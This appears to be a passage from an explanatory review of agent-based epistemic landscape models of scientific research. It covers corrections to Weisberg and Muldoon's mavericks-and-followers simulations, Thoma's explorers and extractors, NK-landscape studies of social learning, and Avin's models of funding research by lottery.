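The two re-examinations rank the strategies differently. In the 2018 simulations, the repaired followers overtook the controls, and the mavericks remained well ahead of both. In the 2015 simulations, the controls came first. The difference seems to come from the controls. For the 2018 simulations, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto rewrote the control rule so that a control surveys all eight neighbouring patches before it moves. With 400 of these controls searching the landscape, progress was close to the 2009 figures. They discuss the error in the follower rule but not the one that kept the original controls from moving. Their ranking is therefore weak evidence of how controls would do under the published rule.

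Changing one comparison in one rule altered the followers' performance tenfold, and it also changed the advice a reader might take from the model. With the original followers, a community needed a large share of mavericks to explore as many approaches as possible, valuable or not. When followers moved only to better patches, the share of mavericks hardly affected how many approaches the community explored, although it still affected how many valuable patches the community found. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto conclude in their 2018 paper that nobody should draw general lessons from a single version of the model. They recommend testing many versions and giving most weight to those whose rules resemble what scientists plausibly do.

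Neither Weisberg nor Muldoon appears to have published a reply to the critique, but they shared their code for both re-examinations and answered Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's questions about it. Later modellers have accepted that coding errors produced some of the central results. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, attributes them to errors in the control and follower rules, though he objects to other parts of Alexander and colleagues' argument.

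### What remains of the 2009 results

The critique refutes the claim that, on this landscape, mavericks vastly outperform controls, the scientists who work alone. Weisberg and Muldoon thought controls were slow because they couldn't learn from one another, and they designed the other two strategies partly to see whether learning would help. The critique also removes that reason for the strategies, because controls were not slow once they could move properly.

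Mavericks still have an advantage over followers, though a smaller one than the original paper reported. In the corrected runs, they covered more of the valuable ground at every community size in the published table, and they did so in the 2018 simulations as well. On this landscape, scientists who prefer untried approaches discover more than those who prefer tried ones. They don't necessarily find the best approaches sooner, since corrected followers reached the peaks about as quickly.

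The errors in the code do not affect the argument that a field should employ mostly followers because mavericks cost more, since the program never included costs. But the argument is now incomplete. Weisberg and Muldoon compared cheap followers with expensive, productive mavericks, and left out controls because they seemed so inefficient. Anyone making the argument today would also have to say what a control costs.

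Alexander and colleagues argue that this model fails to show that a community learns more when its members choose their approaches in different ways, though they don't deny that it may. They add that the swarm, a single strategy that every agent follows, can outperform the mavericks.

The corrected results also do not show that scientists should ignore each other. The controls did better on the same two smooth hills, in a world where research costs nothing and never gives a misleading answer. Some of the measures are questionable too. Pöyhönen points out that a community that reaches the peaks quickly scores well even if all its members then crowd onto the best approach and duplicate one another's work. Different measures can also give very different results. The random walkers found both peaks in 249 steps on average, but after 500 steps they had explored only about 16% of the landscape.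 These benchmarks were good enough to expose a faulty program, but showing how a real field should organise its research is much harder.

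## When does a mix of research strategies beat a single strategy?

On smooth landscapes, a mix of strategies can beat a single one when scientists can see and move well beyond neighbouring patches. The evidence is a model by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which explorers look for new ground and extractors work close to what others have found. When scientists could see and reach only neighbouring patches, a community of explorers alone did better than the mix for most of the search. Thoma compared the mix with only two single-strategy communities, and Alexander and colleagues found that a community sharing a different strategy can also search well.

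### Two objections to the 2009 rules

Thoma begins with an example from economics. John Maynard Keynes published a radically new theory in 1936, but economists were sceptical, and the theory lacked formal models and concrete policy advice. Younger economists such as John Hicks and Paul Samuelson supplied both. Thoma thinks that much of science works like this, and that a good model should be able to show why this division of labour helps.

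Thoma argues that the followers in the 2009 model do not resemble Hicks much, because they spend much of their time on patches that have already been visited. In that model, the first visit to a patch reveals everything the approach can yield, so a second visit adds nothing. Real scientists can read the published results of work similar to their own, so they have little reason to repeat it. Hicks, for example, built on Keynes's book without rewriting it. Thoma accepts that repeating work has benefits, such as catching errors, but she chose to change only the strategies rather than add those benefits to the model.

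Her other objection is that the simulated scientists are too short-sighted. They know only about the eight patches around them and move one patch at a time. If one cycle stands for two months, the 200 cycles in which 400 mavericks covered 90% of the valuable ground would last about 33 years, a plausible lifetime for a specialised field. But a scientist would know nothing of work that they could be doing themselves after four months of research. For example, Hicks might have read an early paper by Keynes on his own topic and never heard of Keynes's famous book.

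### How explorers and extractors choose

Explorers and extractors both go to an untried patch whenever there is one within reach. They differ in which untried patch they prefer.

An explorer tries to stay far from other people's work. If colleagues have visited some of the patches it can see, it picks the untried patch whose nearest visited patch is farthest away. If nobody else has been nearby, it walks straight ahead and climbs hills much as a control does.

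An extractor moves to the untried patch nearest the most significant patch that a colleague has visited. If nobody else has been nearby, it moves to an untried patch at random. Either type moves at random if no untried patches are in view.

One of Thoma's illustrations makes the difference clear. A scientist stands in the middle of nine patches, and the numbers give the significance of those that colleagues have visited:

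| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | untried | untried | 0.2 |
| **Middle** | untried | the scientist | 0.1 |
| **Bottom** | 0.1 | untried | 0 |

An explorer moves to the top left, which is two steps from the nearest visited patch. Every other untried patch is next to a visited one. An extractor moves to the top middle, next to the patch with the best result so far.

Thoma gave the scientists a longer reach by replacing the eight neighbouring patches with all the patches inside a chosen radius. At a radius of ten, a scientist can see more than 300 patches and jump to any of them in one round. The radius therefore determines both how much a scientist knows about other people's research and how easily they can change their own.

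She also changed the measure of success:

share of significance discovered = (total height of the visited patches) ÷ (total height of all patches)

Unlike epistemic progress, this measure gives more credit for a patch near a summit than for one at the foot of a hill.

### Mixed and uniform groups compared

The most detailed results are in an early draft, Thoma's (2013) *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science*. She placed groups of 40 scientists on a landscape with two hills, varied the share of explorers in steps of ten percentage points, and ran each combination 50 times. The table gives the average share of significance discovered. The mixed group had 50% explorers in the runs with neighbouring patches and 40% in the runs with a radius of ten.

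| Reach | Rounds | Extractors only | Mixed | Explorers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring patches | 50 | 1.4% | 8.3% | 14.9% |
| Neighbouring patches | 150 | 29.7% | 59.7% | 67.4% |
| Radius of 10 | 50 | 24.9% | 42.3% | 19.7% |
| Radius of 10 | 150 | 85.4% | 93.3% | 58.4% |

When scientists could reach only neighbouring patches, a group made up only of explorers was ahead until late in the search. After 300 rounds the evenly mixed group led slightly, 91.3% to 89.9%, but by then little was left to find.

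At a radius of two, explorers alone were still ahead after 50 rounds, but a group with 70% explorers had overtaken them by round 100. At a radius of three or more, some mixed group beat both uniform groups at every point Thoma recorded. At a radius of ten, the best share of explorers was between 30% and 50% for the first 200 rounds. Thoma warns against taking these percentages literally, because the differences between mixtures were often very small. She got the same overall results on landscapes with three or four hills.

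The mix also made success more dependable. At a radius of ten, the results of extractor-only groups after 150 rounds had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the mixed groups. Extractors wander at random until one of them finds something valuable, so a group without explorers depends heavily on luck. In a mixed group, the explorers find the hills and the extractors then work outwards from the summits. Explorers make the more significant discoveries briefly at the start, but over the whole search at a radius of ten, extractors discover more than four times as much per move, so exploring is a poor choice for a scientist who cares only about significance.

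The large gap between the mixed group and the explorers at a radius of ten is less impressive than it looks, because the explorers seem to have stopped responding to significance altogether. Explorers climb hills only when they can see nobody else's work, and a scientist who can see 300 patches almost always sees some. The explorers did about as well as a group that worked through the map in any order without repeating a patch. A group of forty, each trying one new patch per round, would visit 2,000 of the 10,201 patches in 50 rounds, or 19.6% of the map. The explorers had found 19.7% of the significance by then. After 150 rounds the two figures are 58.8% and 58.4%.

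A longer reach therefore made explorers perform worse on their own, and any strategy that took significance into account would have had a good chance of beating them. Extractors were harder to beat, but the mixed group still led them by about 17 percentage points after 50 rounds and eight after 150.

### Thoma's restriction

Thoma's one restriction on her conclusion is that a mix does not help if scientists are too inflexible in choosing topics and too ignorant of work unlike their own. An extractor that sees only the neighbouring patches cannot tell which explorer is heading for high ground. It can follow a successful explorer only if one happens to pass beside it.

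In her draft, Thoma gave more weight to a different explanation. Explorers often travel in long straight lines, and extractors avoid patches that others have visited, so an extractor with a short reach can end up trapped by the explorers' trails. If this were the main problem, the result would be an artifact of using a two-dimensional landscape, since a space with more dimensions offers more ways around a trail. Thoma later concluded that trapping could not fully explain the result. Scientists with a radius of two can jump over a trail, yet the mix was still not clearly better for them. She also ran simulations in which trapped extractors with a short reach could temporarily cross trails, and the mix still did not do better.

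She adds that the more flexible and informed scientists are, the more a mix helps. That holds up to a radius of ten, the largest she tested before removing the limit. When scientists could see and reach the whole map, every group became slower. Mixed groups still did best, but the best of them had found only 78.7% of the significance after 300 rounds, compared with nearly 100% at a radius of ten. Extractors on their own had found 55.4%.

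Unlimited information slowed the extractors because they all used it in the same way. Each moved as close as possible to the best discovery anywhere on the map, so once somebody had climbed the higher hill, the extractors crowded around it and neglected the other. When they could see only part of the map, extractors on the lower hill did not know of anything better, so they stayed to finish the work there and the group remained spread out.

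Since a single radius controlled both knowledge and movement, we can't tell from the simulations which matters more. In real research the two ranges often differ. For example, a chemist might read about a new technique in an afternoon but need two years to build the equipment for it. Thoma suggests separating the two ranges in future work.

### The swarm

Alexander and colleagues corrected the errors in the 2009 program and asked how well a community could do if all its members followed the same rule. They borrowed the rule from biologists' models of fish schools and bird flocks. A scientist following this swarm rule learns from journals and conferences what colleagues are working on, and keeps their own approach similar but distinct.

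Each agent in the swarm watches two circular zones around itself. If another agent is in the front half of its zone of repulsion, it turns away from that agent. If there are agents in its zone of orientation but none in its zone of repulsion, it turns towards their average direction. It then takes one step forward. In a flocking swarm, the zone of repulsion is smaller than the zone of orientation, so the agents travel together without colliding. In a repulsing swarm, the zone of orientation is no larger than the zone of repulsion, so the agents only turn away from one another.

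The table compares both kinds of swarm with the corrected controls:

| Agents | Strategy | Mean time to find both peaks | Valuable patches visited after 200 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Controls | 107 | 19% | 27% |
| 10 | Flocking swarm | 167 | 18% | 40% |
| 10 | Repulsing swarm | 151 | 18% | 39% |
| 100 | Controls | 42 | 67% | 74% |
| 100 | Flocking swarm | 64 | 81% | 98% |
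| 100 | Repulsing swarm | 41 | 86% | 99% |

With 100 agents, the swarms covered 81% to 86% of the valuable patches in 200 steps, while mavericks covered 37%. Alexander and colleagues say in a footnote that this comparison is probably not meaningful. Mavericks, followers and controls stay at a peak once they find it, while swarm members never stop moving. Between steps 200 and 500, the mavericks' coverage hardly changed, but the flocking swarm's rose from 81% to 98%.

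A rough calculation supports their caution. A hundred agents make 20,000 visits in 200 steps. If those visits fell at random on the map's 10,201 patches, they would cover 1 − exp(−20,000 ÷ 10,201) of the map, or about 86%. The repulsing swarm covered the same share of the valuable patches. For ten agents, the formula gives 18% after 200 steps and 39% after 500, which again matches the swarm's coverage. The swarm's high coverage is therefore what one would expect from agents that keep walking without regard to where the valuable patches are.

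The time taken to find both peaks is a fairer comparison, and Alexander and colleagues regard it as meaningful. They report that swarms beat mavericks and followers in communities of more than 30. Their figures support this better for the repulsing swarm than for the flocking swarm. With 100 agents, the median time was 37 steps for the repulsing swarm, 54 for mavericks and 57 for the flocking swarm.

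But the swarm has information that the other agents lack. At each step on a hill, a swarm member has a 3% chance in the flocking swarm, or 1.5% in the repulsing one, of sensing the direction of the nearest peak and turning towards it. Alexander and colleagues call this clairvoyance, and justify it by pointing to scientists such as Newton and Einstein, who seemed to intuit the right way to develop a theory. An agent may lose this insight at the next step, when it adjusts to its neighbours again.

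These small chances add up. An agent that spends 30 steps on a hill has a 60% chance of at least one such insight in a flocking swarm and a 36% chance in a repulsing one. Mavericks and controls have to step onto a patch to learn whether it is higher, and they never receive a direction, however long they stay on a hill. Every published swarm result includes clairvoyance, so nobody can tell how much of the swarm's speed comes from it and how much comes from the spacing of the swarm's members.

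The swarm is therefore weak evidence that uniform communities search as well as mixed ones. A rough comparison with Thoma's groups suggests that mixed communities search better. Ten swarm members made 5,000 moves in 500 steps and covered about 40% of the valuable patches. Thoma's mixed group of 40 made 6,000 moves in 150 rounds and found 93% of the significance at a radius of ten, and 60% when it could reach only neighbouring patches. However, the measures differ, and Thoma's scientists had the advantage of avoiding patches that colleagues had already tried.

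### One rule, several roles

Alexander and colleagues' more lasting point is that a mix should be compared with other single strategies as well as the ones it combines. Thoma showed that explorers and extractors together outperform either type alone. Explorers with a long reach respond to where colleagues have been but hardly at all to what they found, while extractors go wherever the best results are and so bunch together. A mixed group benefits because one type uses information that the other ignores. A single strategy that used both kinds of information might do as well, but Thoma did not test one.

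One reason to take this possibility seriously is a model by the philosopher Rogier De Langhe, which Thoma describes. The model has no landscape. Each scientist weighs the benefits of working on an existing theory against those of looking for a new one, and the scientists end up doing different work even though they all reason the same way. De Langhe argues that this adaptive strategy is the ideal way to maintain the right variety of theories.

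A group can also stay varied when all its members follow the same rule, if that rule doesn't require them to copy the best solution. In *Better than best*, Wu (2024) simulated groups whose members copy solutions from one another. Groups whose members picked at random among the solutions better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best. The conference abstract attributes this advantage to members having time to try a range of solutions before they settle, whereas copying the best can lock everyone into a mediocre one. In Alexander and colleagues' terms, these groups have epistemic coordination, at least for a while, without cognitive diversity.

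### When approaches run out

The value of a mix also depends on how quickly scientists can use up an approach. In the 2009 model and in Thoma's, a single visit uses it up. This makes copying worthless and extractors useful, since they stay close to a successful approach without repeating it. Thoma notes that followers would be useful again if the first visitor left some results undiscovered.

Ying, Venkatramanan and Chiu (2015), in *Modeling and Analysis of Scholar Mobility on Scientific Landscape*, built a model in which each visitor to an approach collects a fixed fraction of its remaining significance. If the fraction is 0.5, the first visitor gets half of the total, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, so arriving early matters a great deal. If it is 0.05, the second visitor gets almost as much as the first.

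The scientists in this model include experts, who go to the most significant patch they can see, and conservatives, who prefer patches that somebody has already visited. With fewer than 150 agents, communities made up only of experts progressed more than those of any other single type. In larger communities, experts competed for the same patches, which hurt progress. Seeing further made this competition worse for experts in a mixed community because more of them converged on the same significant patches, as Thoma's extractors did when they could see the whole map. Mavericks were the most sensitive to how fast approaches ran out. Ying and colleagues suggest that fast depletion favours mavericks because they often arrive first.

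Ying and colleagues did not compare the progress of mixed and uniform communities, so their model cannot show that a mix is better. It does suggest that a field needs people who will leave a crowded area and find another if approaches are exhausted quickly. The case for paying people to look elsewhere seems weaker if approaches last longer, because a newcomer then loses little by joining colleagues on a good one.

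All of these landscapes are fairly smooth, so a good result reliably indicates others nearby, and extractors depend on that. Good results indicate this less reliably on rugged landscapes, yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pöyhönen found that those are the landscapes where a mix of mavericks and followers has the advantage.

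## Does learning from others still help on harder problems?

Learning from others can help on harder problems, but the benefit depends on what scientists copy and how well they can judge it. An idea borrowed from a colleague may do harm if the borrower lacks the beliefs that made it work. Moving towards a colleague's whole approach is safer and can get a scientist past dead ends. But if everyone does this, the community crowds into one area and neglects the rest.

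### Beliefs as strings of zeros and ones

Alexander and colleagues thought real research must have more local peaks than the two hills in Weisberg and Muldoon's model, and more interaction between its parts, so they used the NK landscape, a mathematical landscape that biologists developed to study how genes work together. In their version, a scientist's position is a string of N digits, each showing whether the scientist believes a particular proposition (1) or not (0). The propositions range from general theory to details of laboratory technique. With three propositions, the string 101 means that the scientist believes the first and third but not the second. Three propositions allow 2³ = 8 strings, and twenty allow more than a million.

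Each belief contributes a value between 0 and 1, and the height of a string is the average:

height = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) ÷ N

The value of each belief depends on the belief itself and on K of the scientist's other beliefs. If K is 0, a scientist can improve each belief separately, and the landscape has a single peak. As K grows, the landscape becomes more rugged, meaning it has more local peaks and similar strings can differ more in height. At the maximum, K = N − 1, every belief affects the value of every other, and the height of a string is uncorrelated with the heights of the strings next to it.

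A small invented example shows why this matters for copying. Suppose that research on a disease involves three propositions:

1. A virus causes the disease.
2. Antiviral drugs are the best treatment to test.
3. The amount of virus in the blood shows how ill a patient is.

Let K be 1, so that the value of each belief depends on one other belief: belief 1 on belief 2, belief 2 on belief 3, and belief 3 on belief 1. The table gives the values.

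| | Own 0, other 0 | Own 0, other 1 | Own 1, other 0 | Own 1, other 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Belief 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Belief 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Ana starts at 101, which means she believes in the virus and measures it but does not test antiviral drugs. Her height is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.40. When she adopts belief 2 and moves to 111, her height rises to (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.70.

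Ben starts at 000, because he thinks the disease has nothing to do with a virus. His height is (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.60. If he copies Ana's successful change and moves to 010, his height falls to (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.30. He would then be testing antiviral drugs on a disease that he doesn't attribute to a virus, without measuring the virus.

Ben was on a local peak, because changing any one of his beliefs would have lowered his height. He could still have learned from Ana, but only by adopting all three of her beliefs at once, which would have taken him to 0.70.

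### The 2015 simulations

As a baseline, Alexander and colleagues simulated a single scientist working alone. The scientist started with a random string, reversed one randomly chosen belief at each step, and kept the change if it increased the height. They then simulated groups with social learning. Whenever a change helped one member, all the others adopted it without checking whether it helped them too. Alexander and colleagues compare this to a community that publishes every result and always trusts what it reads.

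They first gave every combination of interacting beliefs a random value and ran 100 simulations of 1,000 steps for each choice of N and K. Social learning made almost no difference to the height that scientists reached. With 96 beliefs and K = 16, the average was 0.66 with or without it. Across all choices of N and K, social learning raised the average by at most 0.03, and in one case it lowered the average by 0.01.

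In a second set of simulations, the values followed a pattern. A belief's value was the share of beliefs in its region (itself and the K beliefs around it) that were in the same state as it. If 12 of the 17 beliefs in a region were 1s, a 1 at the centre had a value of 12/17. Copying now made the search much faster. With 96 beliefs and K = 16, the average number of steps fell from about 989 for lone scientists to about 215 with copying. Most of the averages for lone scientists were just below 1,000, so the limit on run length may have cut some searches short and hidden part of the improvement.

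The contrast between the two sets is less clear than it looks. In the second set, the height that scientists reached at K = 16 rose only from 0.90 to 0.92, about as small a gain as some in the first. The large effect was on speed, but Alexander and colleagues give no search times for the landscapes with random values, where copying might also have saved time. At K = 0, for example, a lone scientist eventually reaches the only peak, so copying could get them there sooner but could not raise the final height.

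Alexander and colleagues conclude that whether social learning helps depends on the shape of the landscape, about which we know very little. The hills in Weisberg and Muldoon's 2009 model are smooth, so nearby approaches have very similar values, which favors social learning from the start. Alexander and colleagues accept that there is reason to expect diversity to help with some problems, such as those that split into separate parts or need more skills than any one person has. But they doubt that this kind of model can show that diversity helps science in general.

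### Are real landscapes smooth?

Results from the simpler models would be more relevant if real landscapes were fairly smooth. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, argues that they are, because innovative research usually leads to a chain of further publications along similar lines. Such chains would be rare on an extremely rugged landscape, where a slight change to a successful approach would often ruin it. Sakamoto's own landscape has smooth hills 30 units high, with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to every patch.

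*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that the landscape of scientific frameworks is almost certainly rugged, because choosing one part of a framework constrains the others. For example, a field that adopts calculus as its main language will favour continuous models over discrete ones and local descriptions over global ones. A rival framework that differs in all these ways is hard to reach by changing one thing at a time.

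Both arguments can be right. Sakamoto's observation counts against a landscape on which neighbouring approaches have nothing in common, but it is compatible with one with many peaks, each surrounded by other good approaches. Researchers can also publish on a discovery because it is fashionable, so a long chain of papers doesn't show that the later ones were as valuable as the earlier ones.

Smoothness in Sakamoto's sense may not be enough to make copying worthwhile, either. With 96 beliefs and K = 16, changing one belief affects only 17 of the 96 values. Neighbouring strings therefore tended to have similar heights even in the first set of simulations from 2015, where copying did not improve the final result. Copying a single change is useful only if a change that helps one scientist also helps others with different beliefs.

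### Dead ends and exhausted approaches

Pöyhönen reaches a more favourable conclusion about social learning with a different model. The model has 50 scientists and keeps the grid of 101 by 101 patches and the two hills, the higher of which rises to 1,000 units. To represent harder topics, Pöyhönen scatters small bumps over the landscape, each with a low local peak that is a dead end. In a real field, a badly framed question or an unsuitable instrument might produce such a dead end.

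As in Ying and colleagues' model, scientists gradually use up each patch, here by collecting a fixed fraction of its remaining significance in every step. If the fraction is 0.01, one scientist needs roughly 500 steps to collect 99% of a patch's significance. The community's score, which Pöyhönen calls epistemic work, is the total significance its members have collected. Crowding onto the best patch therefore helps the score only until the patch runs out.

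All scientists follow the same procedure. They keep going in the same direction as long as the ground does not fall. When it does, they look at every colleague on the map and calculate what they would gain by joining each one:

gain per step = (colleague's significance − own significance) ÷ steps needed to reach the colleague

If the best of these gains exceeds a scientist's threshold, the scientist heads for that colleague. Otherwise, they move to a higher neighbouring patch, or stay put if there isn't one. Pöyhönen's social learners have a threshold of about 1, and the individual learners have a threshold of about 100. Suppose a colleague is 30 steps away on a patch worth 600 units more than the scientist's own. The gain is 20 units per step, so a social learner heads for the colleague and an individual learner keeps searching nearby.

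On the smooth landscape, the kind of scientist in the community made little difference. After 400 steps with a fraction of 0.01, individual learners scored 0.405, social learners 0.401, and a community with thresholds spread evenly from 1 to 100 scored 0.411. The individual learners spread out over both hills, while the social learners gathered on one, used it up, and then had to search for the other.

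The bumps changed this. Individual learners got stuck on them, while social learners, who had a better approach to aim for, crossed the low ground between them. At a fraction of 0.01, communities of social learners did significantly better. But they still flocked to one hill. By the time they had exhausted it, after about 500 steps, nobody knew where the other hill was. The bumps made it hard to find again, and many communities had not done so within 1,000 steps.

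Replacing 10 of the 50 social learners with individual learners largely solved this problem, because at least one of the ten was usually still working on the neglected hill and could draw the others there. Communities did best with 10% to 20% individual learners. With more, too many scientists were stuck on bumps.

These percentages apply only to moderately hard topics. With many more bumps, even mixed communities made little progress, and good results became largely a matter of luck. When scientists collected a tenth or more of a patch's significance in each step, individual learners could outperform social learners even on rugged ground, because the few who happened to find the hills could exhaust them without help. Pöyhönen presents the model as a thought experiment about how diversity could help, and has not fitted it to data from any real field.

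A separate experiment suggests that a mix of mavericks and followers can sometimes help on easier problems too. Pöyhönen returned to the 2009 model with its smooth hills and made scientists wait ten steps whenever they entered an unexplored patch. An even mix then reached high ground faster than mavericks alone, because the mavericks slowly opened up new patches and the followers moved quickly behind them. Pöyhönen measured the scientists' average height after 200 steps, which also rises when they crowd onto one peak.

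### Two kinds of difficulty

Pöyhönen's results are compatible with those of Alexander and colleagues because the problems are hard in different ways. The NK landscape is hard because beliefs interact, so a change that helps Ana can harm Ben. On Pöyhönen's landscape, dead ends block the way up. But a patch worth 600 units is worth the same to anyone who arrives while the significance lasts, so a colleague's success is a reliable guide to where to go.

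The models also differ in what scientists copy. In the 2015 simulations, scientists adopt one change and keep the rest of their beliefs, while Pöyhönen's social learners move all the way to a colleague's approach. Pöyhönen adds that the two landscapes represent different things. An NK landscape normally represents the search for the best solution to one problem, so it would be a success if everybody ended up at that solution. The patches of an epistemic landscape are complementary approaches to a topic, so a community that gathers on the best patch leaves valuable work undone.

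A model by the physicist José Fontanari, in *Exploring NK Fitness Landscapes Using Imitative Learning* (2015), helps to connect the two, because its agents move towards a colleague's whole solution on an NK landscape. Each solution is a string of 12 digits. In each step, an agent either reverses a random digit or copies one from the group's best performer. On a landscape with a single peak, five agents who always copied found it with about a fiftieth of the total work that independent agents needed. On a landscape with 53 peaks, groups of more than 12 agents who copied 80% of the time became so firmly trapped that Fontanari could not get them to find the highest one.

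For every group size, however, some lower rate of copying did at least as well as working independently. This resembles Pöyhönen's finding that social learning helps on rugged landscapes until too much of it draws everyone to the same place. But Fontanari's independent agents are a weak baseline. They change digits blindly and keep changes that make their solutions worse, so part of the fiftyfold gain comes from using any information about height at all.

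Other modellers let agents copy a colleague's entire string in one step, but only if it is better than their own. Under this rule, Ben in the example above would move straight to 111. Copying can no longer harm the copier, but it can still harm the group by making everyone's solutions alike too soon. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) found that groups that copied more often improved faster at first but explored less in the long run. Wu found that groups whose members always copied the best solution also ended up with worse solutions when each member could see more colleagues' work.

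Wu also tested a rule in which scientists picked at random among the better solutions. This rule did better than copying the best solution in every setting where scientists spent at least one round on their own work between rounds of copying. When they copied in every round, it sometimes did worse, because the group settled before anyone had explored properly. A community that mixed the two rules did better than one that always copied the best, but worse than one in which everyone picked at random among better solutions.

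### When success is hard to judge

In the landscape models so far, scientists always know how good an approach is. Alexander and colleagues suggest that mistakes could especially hurt mavericks. If somebody visits a peak and wrongly reports it as worthless, mavericks will avoid it because it is no longer new. Mistakes can also mislead scientists who copy. Louis and Dubova (2026) found this in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, where they simulated scientists who see only how well a theory fits the data collected so far.

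The world in their model has three to eight variables. In some regions the variables follow a pattern, and elsewhere there is only noise. Between 20 and 200 scientists run 2,500 experiments over 300 rounds and share some of their data. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network, a program that learns from the data to predict results. Scientists also replace parts of their networks with parts of a colleague's. Those with the worst-looking theories are the most likely to copy, and they prefer colleagues whose theories look best. Louis and Dubova call the strength of these preferences success bias. When it is very weak, scientists copy almost at random.

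Louis and Dubova ran 2,301 simulations with randomly chosen settings and scored each theory on perceived success, which is how well it fits the data scientists have, and actual success, which is how well it fits the true pattern. Perceived success was higher than actual success even when nobody copied anyone. The gap widened as the number of variables grew (rank correlation 0.82), and it was larger in communities with strong success bias.

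Copying apparent success raised the average perceived quality of theories slightly, with a correlation of 0.17. Its effect on actual quality depended on which theories one looks at:

| Theories in the community | Correlation between success bias and actual quality |
|---|---|
| Worst quarter | +0.36 |
| Average | −0.05 |
| Best quarter | −0.57 |

Scientists with poor theories gained by replacing them with better ones, but the community lost the variety from which an outstanding theory might have come. One measure of this variety is the distance between the predictions of scientists studying the same region. Its median was about 21 in the communities with the weakest success bias and about 5 in those with the strongest.

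Louis and Dubova found that the problem remained even in communities with strong success bias where the most influential scientists did tend to have the best theories. The median error of the top quarter of theories was about 88 in these communities, compared with 68 in communities with no success bias. Knowing which existing theory is best helps people abandon bad ones, but it doesn't produce a better one.

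Louis and Dubova then asked what would happen if scientists chose their habits to make their theories look as successful as possible. A computer search for the model settings that achieve this found strong success bias and the most flexible theories available. Compared with randomly chosen settings, these ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success but only at the 32nd for actual success. Copying is only partly responsible for this reversal, because flexible theories fit noise more easily and so look better than they are.

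All the scientists in each simulation had the same degree of success bias, so the study cannot show whether a minority who ignore apparent success would protect a community, as the individual learners do in Pöyhönen's model. Copying what seems to work may also be the better policy where avoiding failures matters more than finding something excellent, even if it means losing outstanding theories. Louis and Dubova, however, think that science depends mainly on its best theories.

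## Should funders choose some research projects by lottery?

Funders have good reason to award some of their money without having reviewers pick the winners, but a lottery is not clearly the best way. In simulations, peer review keeps directing scientists back to familiar topics, and a lottery gets money to people working on other topics. Small equal grants for everyone usually do this about as well, and they do it much better in fields that few outsiders join. Real grant lotteries seem to have attracted a wider range of applicants, but nobody has yet shown that they make the funded research more original.

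One argument for lotteries is that reviewers are unreliable near the cut-off. Avin (2018), in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, describes a test of this using 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. Panels of seven to eleven members had scored each proposal, and the funder had ranked proposals by average score. Nicholas Graves and colleagues simulated alternative panels by drawing at random from the real members' scores, allowing repeats. For example, scores of 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7 and 9 average 5.14. A new draw might produce 3, 4, 4, 4, 6, 9 and 9, which average 5.57 and could be enough to win funding. In the simulations, 9% of proposals always won funding, 61% never did, and 29% sometimes did. Sakamoto adds that only 255 of the 620 proposals actually funded won in every simulation.

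The process is also expensive. Applicants spent an estimated 550 working years on proposals for the same funder's March 2012 round, and that time was worth 14% of the funder's budget.

These findings support drawing lots among proposals that reviewers cannot rank by merit. Epistemic landscape models support a different kind of lottery, among proposals too unfamiliar for reviewers to judge.

### Adding a funder to the model

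In earlier landscape models, scientists choose their own approaches. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019) adds a central funder that decides which proposals go ahead. All the scientists are hill climbers who follow the same rule and ignore one another, so any difference in how they spread out comes from the funding.

A map of 100 by 100 patches has 100 hills of random shape and 50 scientists, who start in random places with grants of two to seven years. Each round represents one year:

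1. Scientists whose grants have ended add the significance of their patch to the community's total. They then apply to work on the best patch in the three-by-three square around them.
2. Newcomers apply with projects at random points on the map.
3. The funder chooses from both groups and awards as many grants as have just ended.
4. Anyone who misses out leaves the simulation.

In a typical year, about ten grants end. Their holders compete with about 40 newcomers for ten new grants, so one applicant in five succeeds, which is close to the rate at many real funders.

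Avin compares five funding rules. In an invented example, two grants have ended and five candidates apply for two new ones:

| Candidate | Significance of project | Familiar to reviewers? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | No | Newcomer |
| B | 0.6 | Yes | Returning |
| C | 0.5 | Yes | Newcomer |
| D | 0.3 | Yes | Returning |
| E | 0.1 | No | Newcomer |

The rules would produce these winners:

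| Rule | How the funder chooses | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal choice | Takes the most significant projects anywhere on the map | A and B |
| Peer review | Takes the most significant projects on familiar ground | B and C |
| Lottery | Draws from all candidates | Any two |
| No newcomers | Renews every grant | B and D |
| Triage | Gives half the grants by peer review on familiar ground and half by lottery on unfamiliar ground | B, and either A or E |

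No real funder could make the ideal choice, because it requires knowing the value of research that nobody has done, but Avin includes it as a benchmark. The rule without newcomers is the most conservative option and resembles the earlier models, in which the same scientists stay for the whole simulation.

The significance of an approach can change in three ways. When a scientist completes a project, the significance of its patch drops to zero. If the project was worth at least 70% of the highest value on the map, it counts as a major discovery. A major discovery also lowers the significance of similar projects, which are now less novel, and creates a new hill at a random place. The new hill represents a line of research that the discovery has opened up. Avin's example is Erwin Chargaff's work on DNA, which affected how scientists valued a later experiment by Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase.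 That experiment then affected the significance of Watson and Crick's work.

### How far can reviewers see?

Each funded project lets reviewers see exactly how significant the patches around it are. Under peer review, the funder rejects every proposal outside this visible area. In the main simulations, reviewers can see two patches away from a project, so each project reveals 21 patches, including its own. With one scientist for every 200 patches, reviewers can judge at most about a tenth of the map at the start, so they reject roughly nine in ten newcomers regardless of merit. A returning scientist moves only one patch and is always visible.

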